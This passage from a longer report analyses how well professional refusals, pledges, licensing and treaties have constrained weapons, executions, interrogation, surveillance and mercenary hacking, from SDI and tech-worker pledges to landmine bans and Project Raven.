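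By May 1986, some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Few pledges have covered so much of a scientific field. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that 75 per cent of Princeton's physics faculty signed.

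The organisers had two ideas about how the pledge might stop SDI. Their first petition said that the programme depended "crucially" on individual scientists and engineers, as Physics Today reported in July 1985. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, replied that very little of its research was basic science and that only a small percentage of the technical community had signed. Worden had an interest in playing the pledge down, but the petition's claim was doubtful, because most of the money did go to laboratories and military contractors that the pledge didn't reach. Even on campus, up to a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported that November.

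People in government and industrial laboratories had little control over the source of their funding, so a pledge might have meant promising to resign. Their own petition therefore only asked Congress to limit the programme. The professors could more easily do without the money, but they also took some risk. Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defence, told a Senate committee that he was not keen on funding even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

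The pledge also had a political aim. Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, warned in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that if many academics took SDI grants, its officials would present this to Congress as strong university support. The pledge made that harder, but it also drew criticism from scientists who shared the signers' doubts about SDI. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina argued against pressuring colleagues over their research.

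SDI kept growing, but more slowly than Reagan wanted. Congress gave it $1.6 billion for 1985 and $3.5 billion of the $5.4 billion the administration requested for 1987, according to Physics Today's *SDI*. Managers cut back several technologies, including space-based lasers. In 1988 Reagan complained that the cuts had set the programme back "one to two years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep ‘Star Wars’ Alive*.

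This is one of the few cases in which the buyer gave a figure for the delay, though a president asking for more money had reason to exaggerate it. It is less clear how much the pledge contributed, because Congress was also short of money and a panel of computer programmers had concluded that writing reliable software for the system was virtually impossible. Congress's technology advisers also said that no defence could protect nearly everyone against a determined Soviet attack. The pledge probably added to these doubts by showing how many physicists shared them. There is no sign that a shortage of scientists slowed SDI.

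### Promises in the technology industry

The Never Again pledge of 2016 responded to Donald Trump's talk of a database of Muslims, but its signers also refused to "facilitate mass deportations". It began with about 60 signers and eventually had nearly 3,000, including staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Organisers checked each signature by hand. According to Fast Company, signers whose employers did work the pledge ruled out were to raise the issue with managers, blow the whistle, protest and, as a last resort, resign.

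On 2 December The Intercept reported that only Twitter, of nine technology companies, said it would refuse to help build a Muslim registry. Within days of the pledge, Apple, Google and Uber had said they would refuse too, according to the ACLU, which credits public pressure and later employed the pledge's lead organiser, Leigh Honeywell. The promise required little of the companies. Linux Magazine's *Taking a stand for ethical tech* reported that Facebook said nobody had asked it to build a registry. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, reportedly called the concern a "straw man".

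The Trump administration never openly commissioned such a registry, so nobody knows whether the signers would have kept their word or whether the government could have managed without them. The government had already run a similar programme after the attacks of September 2001, registering tens of thousands of men, nearly all from Muslim countries. It scrapped that programme's rules only in the weeks after the pledge appeared.

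The promise about deportations was tested, because several signers' employers kept selling services to the immigration agencies. Some workers protested, but nobody seems to have counted how many signers refused the work or resigned over it. The organisers had hoped colleagues would hold signers to the pledge, but they could not do so without such a count. Speaking up was also risky. At a meeting of more than 100 tech workers in San Francisco in 2018, many would talk to KQED only anonymously, and one said his company had threatened to fire him if he spoke to the press again.

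Students had less to lose than employees. In September 2019, more than 1,200 students at 17 campuses pledged not to apply for jobs, interview or accept offers at Palantir while it had contracts with ICE, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019). Organizers reasoned that cutting off recruits would threaten Palantir's growth. The pledge later reached 3,788 signatures across 38 local campaigns, according to Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE*.

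Palantir kept ICE as a client, and in 2025 it took on the agency's ImmigrationOS project. If the number of signatures needed to make the company drop ICE had been equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5,000, there was a 76 per cent chance that 3,788 would have been enough. Palantir's decision to keep ICE suggests that no number in that range would have been enough, or that the company thought few of the signers were people it would have hired.

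The students also wanted universities to shut Palantir out. Duke University refused to suspend the company from career fairs, and the dean of its engineering school defended campus access even for companies that people find objectionable, according to Campus Reform's *Duke students sign pledge not to apply for jobs at Palantir*. Some conferences did drop Palantir as a sponsor, which hurt its image more than its staffing. The company has also begun recruiting straight from high school, and Alex Karp told investors in 2025 that once people join Palantir "no one cares" whether or where they studied, Fortune (2025) reported. Karp's stated complaints were about admissions standards and campus politics, so the high school recruiting was probably not a response to the pledge, but it weakens any future pledge limited to elite universities.

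A pledge by leaders in the field has fared little better. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that works on dangerous technologies, announced that 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations had promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that choose and kill targets without human control. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) warned that these weapons could become instruments of oppression when linked to surveillance systems. It has since collected 5,218 signatures.

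Elon Musk signed the pledge, but in February 2026 two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, were competing in a secretive Pentagon contest to produce swarms of autonomous drones that obey voice commands, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and so did its head, Demis Hassabis. In 2025 Hassabis also put his name to the post explaining Google's new AI principles, which no longer included the company's earlier promise on weapons.

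A DeepMind researcher called Turner resigned after Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, having failed to get safeguards into it, according to *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner had tried to use the pledge as leverage. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner asked senior people to act, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed the pledge in 2018. Nearly all of them refused. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave, and argued in Transformer that a pledge "binds, even when it is personally costly". Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal, but was only guessing that Dean didn't threaten to leave.

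None of this proves that anyone broke the pledge. A person can still choose a drone swarm's targets, and selling the Pentagon a general-purpose model may or may not count as "support" for autonomous weapons. The pledge named no one to decide such questions, so each signer could choose the convenient reading. It gave critics a standard to quote, as Polaroid's promise did in 1977, but quoting it has not changed the contracts so far.

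### Doctors, drug makers and executions

Medicine has a written rule against a specific act and boards that can take away a licence, both of which these pledges lacked. The American Medical Association has said since 1980 that doctors should not take part in executions. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology warned that it would withdraw certification from members who took part. Anaesthetists without that certificate can still practise legally, but many hospitals will not hire them.

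The clearest success came in California in February 2006. A federal judge, worried that the prisoner Michael Morales might be conscious and in pain during his execution, required medical professionals to take part if the state used its usual drugs. Two anaesthetists agreed, then withdrew hours beforehand when they learned that they might have to intervene if Morales woke. Their withdrawal stopped the execution because the court had required medical participation and the state could not find replacements in time. California has executed nobody since, although lawsuits and a governor's moratorium in 2019 explain most of the later delay.

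Elsewhere, states got around the medical profession's objections to doctors taking part in executions. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board could not, because state law required a doctor to be present. Other states passed laws that protect such doctors from discipline or hide their names, or gave the work to nurses, paramedics and prison staff. No medical board is known to have taken away a doctor's licence for helping at an execution.

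The drug companies had more effect than the doctors. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic most states used in executions, stopped producing it in 2011 after Italy, where the company planned to make it, demanded a guarantee that none would go to executioners. The Danish company Lundbeck then restricted sales of the main substitute, and the European Union controlled exports. By 2016, when Pfizer tightened its restrictions, states could no longer buy any approved execution drug on the open market.

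South Carolina's execution drugs expired in 2013, and officials could not buy more until a 2023 law let them keep the supplier's name secret. Executions resumed in September 2024, 13 years after the previous one. Even allowing for executions that courts might have blocked anyway, the lack of drugs plausibly caused a delay of around ten years, far longer than any surveillance company's withdrawal has caused. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions, saying that manufacturers might stop selling the state medicines for patients if it used their products in executions.

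States determined to continue executions adapted sooner. Texas bought drugs from pharmacies that mix them to order. Other states switched to different drugs, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. Nationally, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, partly because juries were imposing fewer death sentences. They rose above 40 again in 2025.

The manufacturers were in a nearly ideal position to refuse. They earned almost nothing from execution drugs compared with their sales to hospitals, and the prisons had few other suppliers. European law also made it harder for another supplier to replace them.

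### Psychologists and interrogation

Psychologists advised interrogators at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, and two of them designed the CIA's programme of brutal interrogations. Psychiatrists also advised interrogators at Guantánamo until their professional association ruled out direct participation in 2006. The Pentagon then said that it would try to shift the work to psychologists, whose association still allowed it.

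The American Psychological Association barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations only after an investigation it had commissioned found that some of its officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethics rules loose. The report was published in July 2015, and the association's council voted for the ban the next month, with one vote against. By the end of the year, the military had withdrawn psychologists from most work with detainees at Guantánamo, including some of the detainees' mental health care.

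The ban changed a military practice unusually quickly for a professional rule, but it came more than six years after President Barack Obama had ended the CIA programme by executive order, so it stopped none of the interrogations that had caused the scandal. It could matter more if a later government tried to revive them. Enforcement is again weak. The association can expel members, but states license them, and state boards had rejected several complaints against psychologists involved in the earlier interrogations.

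### Why computing has no licence to lose

Almost anyone may write software for a living. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national examination followed in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the engineering boards dropped it in 2019. Most programmers had no reason to take it, because American states generally let companies employ unlicensed engineers to design their products. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's largest society, also opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about building reliable software for a licence to assure the public of anything.

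The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code of ethics, last revised in 2018, under which members should avoid harm, collect no more personal information than a system needs, and consider blowing the whistle if their managers ignore serious risks. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but an expelled engineer can still legally work, and most of the world's programmers never joined. The code also has no equivalent of the medical rule against doctors taking part in executions, so a member who builds a network of licence-plate readers can argue that catching car thieves is a legitimate purpose.

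Some evidence suggests that the ACM code of ethics has little influence on programmers' decisions. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code. Their answers did not differ noticeably from the others'. Short written scenarios may miss the code's main use, which is to give employees who already object to a project something more respected than their own opinion to cite. The ACM can also advise lawmakers. In 2020 its American policy committee called for suspending face recognition wherever it threatened people's rights.

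A licence would give refusal more force only if the law reserved certain work for licence holders. Even then, legislators who wanted the surveillance could exempt the police, much as states protected doctors who helped at executions. A narrower requirement might be easier to pass, such as a city rule that an independent, licensed engineer must certify a face recognition system's error rates before the police use it. If engineers refused to sign, the police could not turn to the vendor's own staff, just as California could not replace the anaesthetists with prison guards.

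## What arms manufacturing shows about refusal

Arms makers, like many surveillance companies, sell mainly to governments that say national security depends on the product. People have refused to make or move weapons for more than a century, long enough to see what happened to the weapons afterwards.

### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the University of Liverpool, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he concluded that Germany would not have one before the war ended, and in December he left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds at that point.

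The project stayed on schedule without him. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Los Alamos had many other physicists, and the project as a whole employed more than 100,000 people.

Rotblat might have had more effect if colleagues had followed him, but officials told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. They also had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post about his later work. Glover thought one scientist's refusal could make another hesitate, but Rotblat's colleagues did not know he had refused.

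Rotblat's influence came later. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat, by then a medical physicist in London, worked out from Japanese measurements that the bomb had produced far more fallout than officials had admitted, and he published the result. A scientist who still had access to weapons secrets would have risked prosecution for doing that. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met privately to discuss arms control. The meetings contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

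Rotblat could probably have done much of this even if he had stayed at Los Alamos until the end of the war. Leo Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, who both worked on the bomb until 1945, also attended the first Pugwash conference. Leaving early gave Rotblat unusual moral authority, but staying out of weapons work after the war mattered more, because it left him free to publish.

### Dockers who would not load arms

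Dockers can delay a weapons shipment without rare skills, because a ship cannot leave with cargo that nobody will load. In May 1920, London dockers refused to load the *Jolly George* with munitions for Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. The ship sailed without the munitions. That summer, dockers in Danzig, then Poland's main outlet to the sea, refused to unload arms for the Polish army.

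Poland still got its weapons. Allied troops unloaded the ships in Danzig, France kept sending supplies, and Poland had won the war by the autumn. It then built its own port at Gdynia, partly to avoid relying on Danzig again. The London refusal may have had more effect on British politics. In August, British unions threatened a general strike if the government joined the war. The government stayed out, though ministers were already reluctant to fight another war.

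In June 2025, dockers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, refused to load about 14 tonnes of metal links for machine-gun ammunition onto a ship bound for Israel. The ship left for Genoa without them. A large cargo plane can carry 14 tonnes, so a buyer could have paid to have the links flown in within days. Dockers can do more to delay tanks and howitzers, which are harder to fly. They could also hold up cameras or servers, but not surveillance software, which crosses borders over the internet.

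### The Lucas plan

Refusing is easier for workers who have something else to make. In the mid-1970s Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did about half its work for the military, was cutting jobs. Its shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, asked their colleagues what else the factories could produce. In January 1976 the stewards published a plan with about 150 ideas, including heat pumps, kidney machines, wind turbines and a hybrid car engine.

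In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace proposed that the company make civilian products, both to save jobs and to reduce arms work. They did not threaten to stop making military parts. Managers rejected the plan, and the Labour government did not force them to accept it. The company later dismissed Mike Cooley, a leading figure in the plan. Several of the proposed products have since found large markets, so the ideas were viable. But the stewards had no vote on what the company made, and employees who petition technology companies have the same weakness.

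The plan therefore did not slow arms production. An engineer who objects to surveillance can often find civilian work by changing employers, which was harder for a toolmaker in a town with one large factory.

### The campaign against mine makers

The best evidence that stigma can restrain arms makers comes from anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 Human Rights Watch began writing to 47 American companies that had made mines, parts for them or the equipment that scatters them. It asked each to renounce such work and warned that campaigners would publicly shame those that did not.

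Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) reported that 17 companies had agreed to keep their components out of antipersonnel mines, 17 had refused and 13 had not replied in writing. Motorola agreed first and wrote 40 pages of internal guidelines on how to do this. By 2000, 20 companies (43 per cent) had agreed, according to figures in Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*.

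Mines did not seem to be a significant source of income for any of the 47 companies. If companies give way whenever a protest would cost them more than the business is worth, nearly all of them should have agreed. Raytheon had already sold the business that supplied mine parts, but it still declined, saying it did not generally make formal promises of this kind. Alliant Techsystems, which had won $336 million of contracts for anti-personnel and anti-tank mines over about ten years, replied that companies like itself had not contributed to the world's landmine problem. Some companies may also have worried about offending the Pentagon, whose business was worth far more to them than mines alone.

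The promises did not interrupt production, because the last large contracts had ended in late 1996 and the Pentagon planned no more purchases until at least 2004. If the Pentagon had decided to buy mines sooner, it could probably have found other suppliers, because American mines contained ordinary electronic parts like those used in pagers and refrigerators, and 27 of the companies had not promised to stop. The promises therefore caused no known net delay, although they may have made a new order politically harder.

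### What the mine treaty achieved

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Canada and other governments had drafted it with campaigners outside the United Nations' usual disarmament talks, where a single country could block agreement. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

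The United States, where the companies had made their promises, never joined the treaty, and neither did Russia or China. But the treaty seems to have influenced some countries outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States produced no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In the late 1990s the US Army also started buying a version of one mine system without its anti-personnel mines, because it expected a one-year American moratorium on their use. Congress cancelled the moratorium, but the Army still received 13,000 of the anti-tank mines.

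Deaths and injuries probably fell too, though nobody knows by how much. In 1997 Human Rights Watch estimated that there were more than 26,000 victims a year. In 2025 researchers recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives. The later figure counts only recorded cases, so the true fall may be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

### Investors and the last American cluster bombs

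A second treaty, signed in 2008, bans cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which lie unexploded until a civilian disturbs them. Norway's state pension fund and other large investors refused to own shares in companies that made mines or cluster munitions, and Belgium and several other countries passed laws against such investments. The Norwegian fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering over mines in 2002. It was 2015 before the company said it no longer made either weapon, so exclusion by investors was at most a slow form of pressure.

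In the United States, campaigners concentrated on Textron, which also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters. On 30 August 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making the last cluster bomb still produced in the country. Three months earlier, the government had suspended transfers of the weapon to Saudi Arabia, which had used it in Yemen. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) adds that in June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of blocking such transfers by law, and that peace groups protested at a Textron plant in July.

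Campaigners claimed much of the credit for Textron's decision to stop making cluster munitions. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* says they had spent years urging investors to drop the company, and Human Rights Watch (2016) called the 2008 treaty "crucial". Textron gave a narrower reason. It relied on foreign buyers, whose purchases needed approval from the president's administration and Congress, and it told investors that the "current political environment" made approval hard to get, according to Inside Defense.

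These explanations are compatible, since campaigners helped create that political environment. But the American military had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007, so Textron was already losing its market when the protests reached its gates. It also left the market slowly, and was still delivering the bombs throughout 2017, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*.

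Textron's exit ended production of one weapon, but the United States government kept its old cluster munitions and its legal right to order more. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* says the government took no steps to ban production after Textron's announcement. In 2023, the government began sending its old cluster munitions to Ukraine.

### Europe returns to mines

Most members of the mine treaty kept to it until they felt threatened. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the danger from Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership, although the treaty has no provision for that. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped American limits on where troops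 could use mines.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes the reversal above all to new assessments of Russian tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Political changes in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's population and economy. Campaigners could not easily have influenced any of these causes.

Finland finished destroying more than a million mines in August 2015. It now wants to buy another million from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million and hopes production will start in 2028. Unless it imports mines sooner, it will have gone more than 12 years without a stockpile. A law that bound the buyer caused this net delay, which is large compared with the delay from any surveillance company's withdrawal.

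Finland seems to have no trouble finding companies to make the new mines. About half a dozen have the capacity, and several are willing, an army colonel said in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The government isn't offering start-up subsidies. Lithuania also expects its own industry to make mines, and the head of its defence industry association said the industry could supply Ukraine too, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines, officials say*. In these countries, at least, stigma did not deter manufacturers for long once making mines was legal and the government wanted to buy them.

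The treaty still binds 162 countries, as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported in November. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the high number of casualties in 2025 partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The treaty has weakened most where people most fear invasion, but it has lasted much longer than Google's promise about weapons and surveillance. Members must also give six months' notice before leaving, and they cannot complete a withdrawal while at war.

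### Recruits and money

Stigma might also slow arms production by making it hard for companies to hire graduates or raise money. During the Vietnam War, American students protested against recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm, an incendiary weapon that sticks to skin. Napalm brought in a tiny share of Dow's revenue, but Dow kept making it until 1969, when another company won the contract with a lower bid and the military continued to be supplied.

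During the war in Gaza, British students protested against arms companies at careers fairs, and some companies stayed away. It is hard to tell how much of the shortage of engineers that arms makers report comes from moral objections, because they are also short of welders and staff with security clearances, and they compete with civilian employers for many of the same people. They can also offer higher pay, as employers in other disreputable industries seem to do.

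There is better evidence that stigma made it harder for arms companies to raise money, especially small ones in Europe. Many banks and funds had rules against financing arms, and the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the European Union's member states, would not finance military projects. A 2024 study for the European Commission estimated that small defence companies were short of up to €4 billion in loans and investment. Some of that gap probably had nothing to do with ethics, because small companies that depend on slow government orders are risky investments.

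Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 quickly changed investors' minds about arms companies. The Swedish bank SEB had barred its funds from investing in them in 2021, but it let some funds do so again from April 2022. The European Investment Bank relaxed its rules in 2024 and again in 2025, though it still excluded weapons and ammunition. World military spending rose 9.4 per cent in 2024, to $2.7 trillion, and in June 2025 most NATO members agreed to aim for 5 per cent of national income on defence and related spending by 2035. Shares in the German arms maker Rheinmetall rose more than tenfold between early 2022 and mid-2025.

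Some of the new money also pays for surveillance. The arms company Anduril started with surveillance towers for the American border. In June 2025 it raised $2.5 billion from investors, who valued it at $30.5 billion. A fund that drops its objections to arms makers may therefore also finance border surveillance without separately deciding to.

Mines and cluster munitions kept more of their stigma than other weapons. In 2025 the European Commission moved to narrow one of its rules for sustainable investment, so that the rule would exclude only makers of weapons banned by treaty, rather than makers of "controversial" weapons in general. Investors could return to most of the arms industry, but many still avoided the few products that treaties banned.

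### Why a mine is easier to ban than a surveillance tool

The mine treaty applies to a munition designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An inspector can look at an object and decide whether it fits that description. Officials can then count the stockpile and destroy it in front of observers. But if a government promises to delete a face recognition database, outsiders have little chance of finding a copy it kept.

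Mines have few civilian uses, so a country that gives them up loses little outside its army. But face recognition also unlocks phones, and the cloud service that stored Palestinian phone calls can store hospital records. A treaty that banned such tools altogether would also stop many uses that nobody objects to. The autonomous-weapons pledge had a similar weakness for general-purpose AI models.

This also makes it harder for investors to exclude surveillance companies. Norway's fund could sell its shares in a mine maker with little effect on its returns. But in November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government rewrote the fund's rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, which are among its largest holdings.

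But the parts of a mine, such as resistors, were often as ordinary as cloud storage. Campaigners asked Motorola not to knowingly sell parts intended for mines, rather than trying to ban the parts themselves, and the treaty banned the finished weapon. Lawmakers can similarly ban a particular surveillance product or use without banning the underlying technology. Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, which is close to what Clearview does. It has also restricted live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and tracing suspects in serious crimes.

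Surveillance law is most likely to fail where it allows exceptions, such as for national defence. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines allows no such exception, so Finland had to leave it openly, after a parliamentary vote and six months' notice. A government that wants more surveillance can often stay within the law by interpreting an exception more broadly, which gives campaigners much less warning.

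## Mercenaries and hired hackers

Most trained soldiers would never fight in a foreign war for money, and few jobs have a worse reputation. Governments and companies that want mercenaries still find them, because they need so few. In the mid-1990s the South African company Executive Outcomes helped change the course of civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone with no more than several hundred men in each.

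Suppose 100,000 people have the training for such work and a company needs 500 of them. It will run short only if more than 99.5 per cent refuse. Elite hackers are much rarer. If 1,000 people can do the work and a spyware maker needs 50, it will run short once more than 95 per cent refuse. These numbers are illustrative. Even in the smaller group, nearly everyone would have to refuse, and the employer could still win some of them over with higher pay.

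### A convention that few states joined

The United Nations' *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* (1989) makes it a crime to hire a mercenary as well as to be one. It needed 22 members to take effect, and did so in October 2001. By September 2025 it had 37 members, far fewer than the landmine treaty's 162. The United States, Britain, Russia, China and South Africa had not joined.

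The convention's definition is also narrow. In wartime, a mercenary is someone recruited to fight who does it mainly for private gain and is promised much higher pay than local soldiers of similar rank. The person must also not be a citizen or resident of a country at war, a member of its armed forces, or on official duty for another state. A fighter who fails any one of these tests is not a mercenary, so a government can avoid the ban by enlisting foreigners in its own army. Cuba joined in 2007 but called the test of unusually high pay pointless.

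Colombia decided to join in March 2026, and UN experts welcomed the move (JURIST, *UN experts welcome anti-mercenary law in Colombia*, 2026). It had not yet completed the paperwork when Herman and MacLeod discussed the decision in late November (*Ensuring accountability and remedy for victims of mercenarism*, 2026). Decades of civil war have left Colombia with many experienced soldiers, and a UN group found a surge of them in foreign conflicts (Thompson, *UN Group Finds Surge of Colombian Mercenaries in Conflicts Around the World*, 2026).

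### South Africa's law and the end of Executive Outcomes

South Africa had a similar surplus of soldiers in the early 1990s, when its army shrank as apartheid ended. Executive Outcomes, which the former officer Eeben Barlow had founded in 1989, hired many of them. In Angola they fought the UNITA rebels, whom some of them had helped as soldiers a few years earlier.

South Africa's new government disapproved, and its *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act 15 of 1998* took effect in September 1998. The law banned fighting for private gain and required South Africans to get permission before giving other military help abroad. Executive Outcomes closed on 31 December 1998. The law probably helped to end the company, but Executive Outcomes had already left Angola and Sierra Leone, where it had run its two best-known operations.

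Many of Executive Outcomes' employees found work with other military companies, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2011), whose experts visited South Africa in 2010. The experts heard that much of the industry had moved abroad or gone underground to escape the law. They cited an estimate that 2,000 to 4,000 South Africans were working for private military and security companies in Iraq, several times as many as Executive Outcomes had sent to any war.

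South African companies became smaller and more specialised, and mostly stayed out of combat. The law may have pushed them that way, but the war in Iraq had also created a huge demand for armed guards, which would have drawn them into guarding anyway.

Few people had much reason to fear the law. By late 2010 prosecutors had brought eight cases and won six, all against individuals. Several ended in plea bargains and fines. A court fined François Rouget, who had recruited fighters for Ivory Coast, 100,000 rand, later reduced to 75,000. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, paid three million rand for helping to finance a failed 2004 coup in Equatorial Guinea. Prosecutors struggled to collect evidence in war zones, and even to prove, as the law required, that Iraq was in an "armed conflict".

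The coup attempt led parliament to pass a stricter law in 2006. President Thabo Mbeki did not sign it until November 2007, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *South African Mercenary Legislation Enacted* (2008). It was still not in force in 2011, according to UN News' *Outsourcing to private security contractors threatens rights, UN panel warns* (2011). Barlow had returned to the business by 2015, when he led a company that trained Nigerian troops to fight the Islamist group Boko Haram.

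By 2008 military companies were also increasingly looking for recruits in developing countries such as Namibia, according to IRIN's *South Africa*. Russia's Wagner Group recruited in prisons, offering pardons as well as pay. In early 2023 the US government estimated that 40,000 of Wagner's 50,000 fighters in Ukraine were convicts. A law in one country can do little to stop employers who can recruit in so many other places.

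### Project Raven

Governments that want to spy on phones and computers need people with rare training, much of which other governments have paid for. They cannot fill these jobs with prisoners, so refusal to work should have a better chance of succeeding here than in work that prisoners can do.

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore company, to help build its cyber programmes. CyberPoint's team included more than a dozen former US intelligence staff, and its work became known as Project Raven. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) recounts that new employees learned only in a follow-up briefing that the project's real purpose was to spy for the Emirati government. The first targets were members of Islamic State, but later targets included other governments, journalists and human rights activists.

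David Evenden moved to Abu Dhabi in August 2014, four days after his military service with the NSA ended. In Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*, Evenden said he had believed the job was purely defensive. He had doubts soon after arriving, but leaving early would have meant repaying his moving costs, and he did not have the roughly $30,000 he thought he would need. It is hard for workers to refuse a job on principle when the employer lies about it and then makes it expensive to leave.

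In 2015 the Emiratis asked the team to spy on Qatar's government and track its royal family, and some of the Americans objected. The Emiratis cancelled CyberPoint's contract and moved the project to DarkMatter, a local company. Staff who transferred got large raises, with some analysts earning more than $200,000 and some managers close to $500,000. More than half a dozen people, including Evenden, left instead. Evenden recalled that about 35 Americans worked there by then, so roughly a fifth, or somewhat more, refused to go on.

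The spying continued and grew more aggressive. DarkMatter's targets came to include three American journalists, and the conduct US prosecutors later charged continued until November 2019, nearly four years after the departures. Refusal seems to have raised pay without stopping the work, consistent with the labour market model for a wealthy customer. But some of the extra pay may have compensated workers for the legal risk of working directly for a foreign company rather than for moral discomfort. DarkMatter also recruited elsewhere. Israeli newspapers reported in 2019 that it was offering veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 up to about $1 million a year.

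The objectors had more effect by sharing what they knew. The FBI contacted those who had come home in early 2016. Lori Stroud, who had transferred to DarkMatter, was later pushed aside after questioning its spying on Americans. She gave information to the FBI and an interview to Reuters, which published its investigation in 2019. The investigation led to a change in American law.

### Penalties for the hackers

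In September 2021 three of the project's managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, admitted to conspiring to break American hacking and arms-export laws. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). They had to pay a total of $1,685,000, based on what they had earned, and get approval before taking any hacking job in that period. They can never again work for the Emirati security services or hold an American security clearance. The U.S. Department of State (2022) also barred them for three years from any business covered by its arms-export rules.

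Evenden thought this set a terrible precedent, because the charges concerned harm to American computers and left Americans almost free to hack foreign ones from abroad. Folio and Van Grack, a former senior Justice Department official, disagreed. They argued that the men got lenient terms because so many colleagues had done similar work, some of it under a US licence, and that later defendants could not claim ignorance.

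The financial penalties alone might not deter anyone. A manager who earned $500,000 a year for four years and then paid $750,000, the largest of the three penalties, would still keep $1.25 million before tax. Losing a clearance for life matters more to someone who hopes to return to American intelligence work, but not everyone does. ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, hired Gericke in 2019 and publicly stood by him after the settlement.

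In March 2022 Congress banned former intelligence staff with sensitive knowledge from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. A congressional aide credited the 2019 investigation for the law, according to Reuters' *US bars ex-spies from becoming ‘mercenaries’* (2022). Congress later made the ban permanent for six countries, including China and Russia, and violators can get up to five years in prison, according to the text on FindLaw. The 30-month rule would probably have kept Evenden out of Abu Dhabi until February 2017, more than a year after CyberPoint lost the project.

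But the Emirates are not among the six countries, so a former NSA hacker can work for them after the waiting period. Congress also made exemptions easier to get in December 2024. The head of an intelligence agency can now waive the ban if the job will not harm national security. Before that, the director of national intelligence had to find that an exemption from the 30-month ban was necessary to advance national security. The law doesn't apply to hackers trained by other countries, such as the Israelis DarkMatter was trying to recruit.

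### NSO Group after the 2021 trade listing

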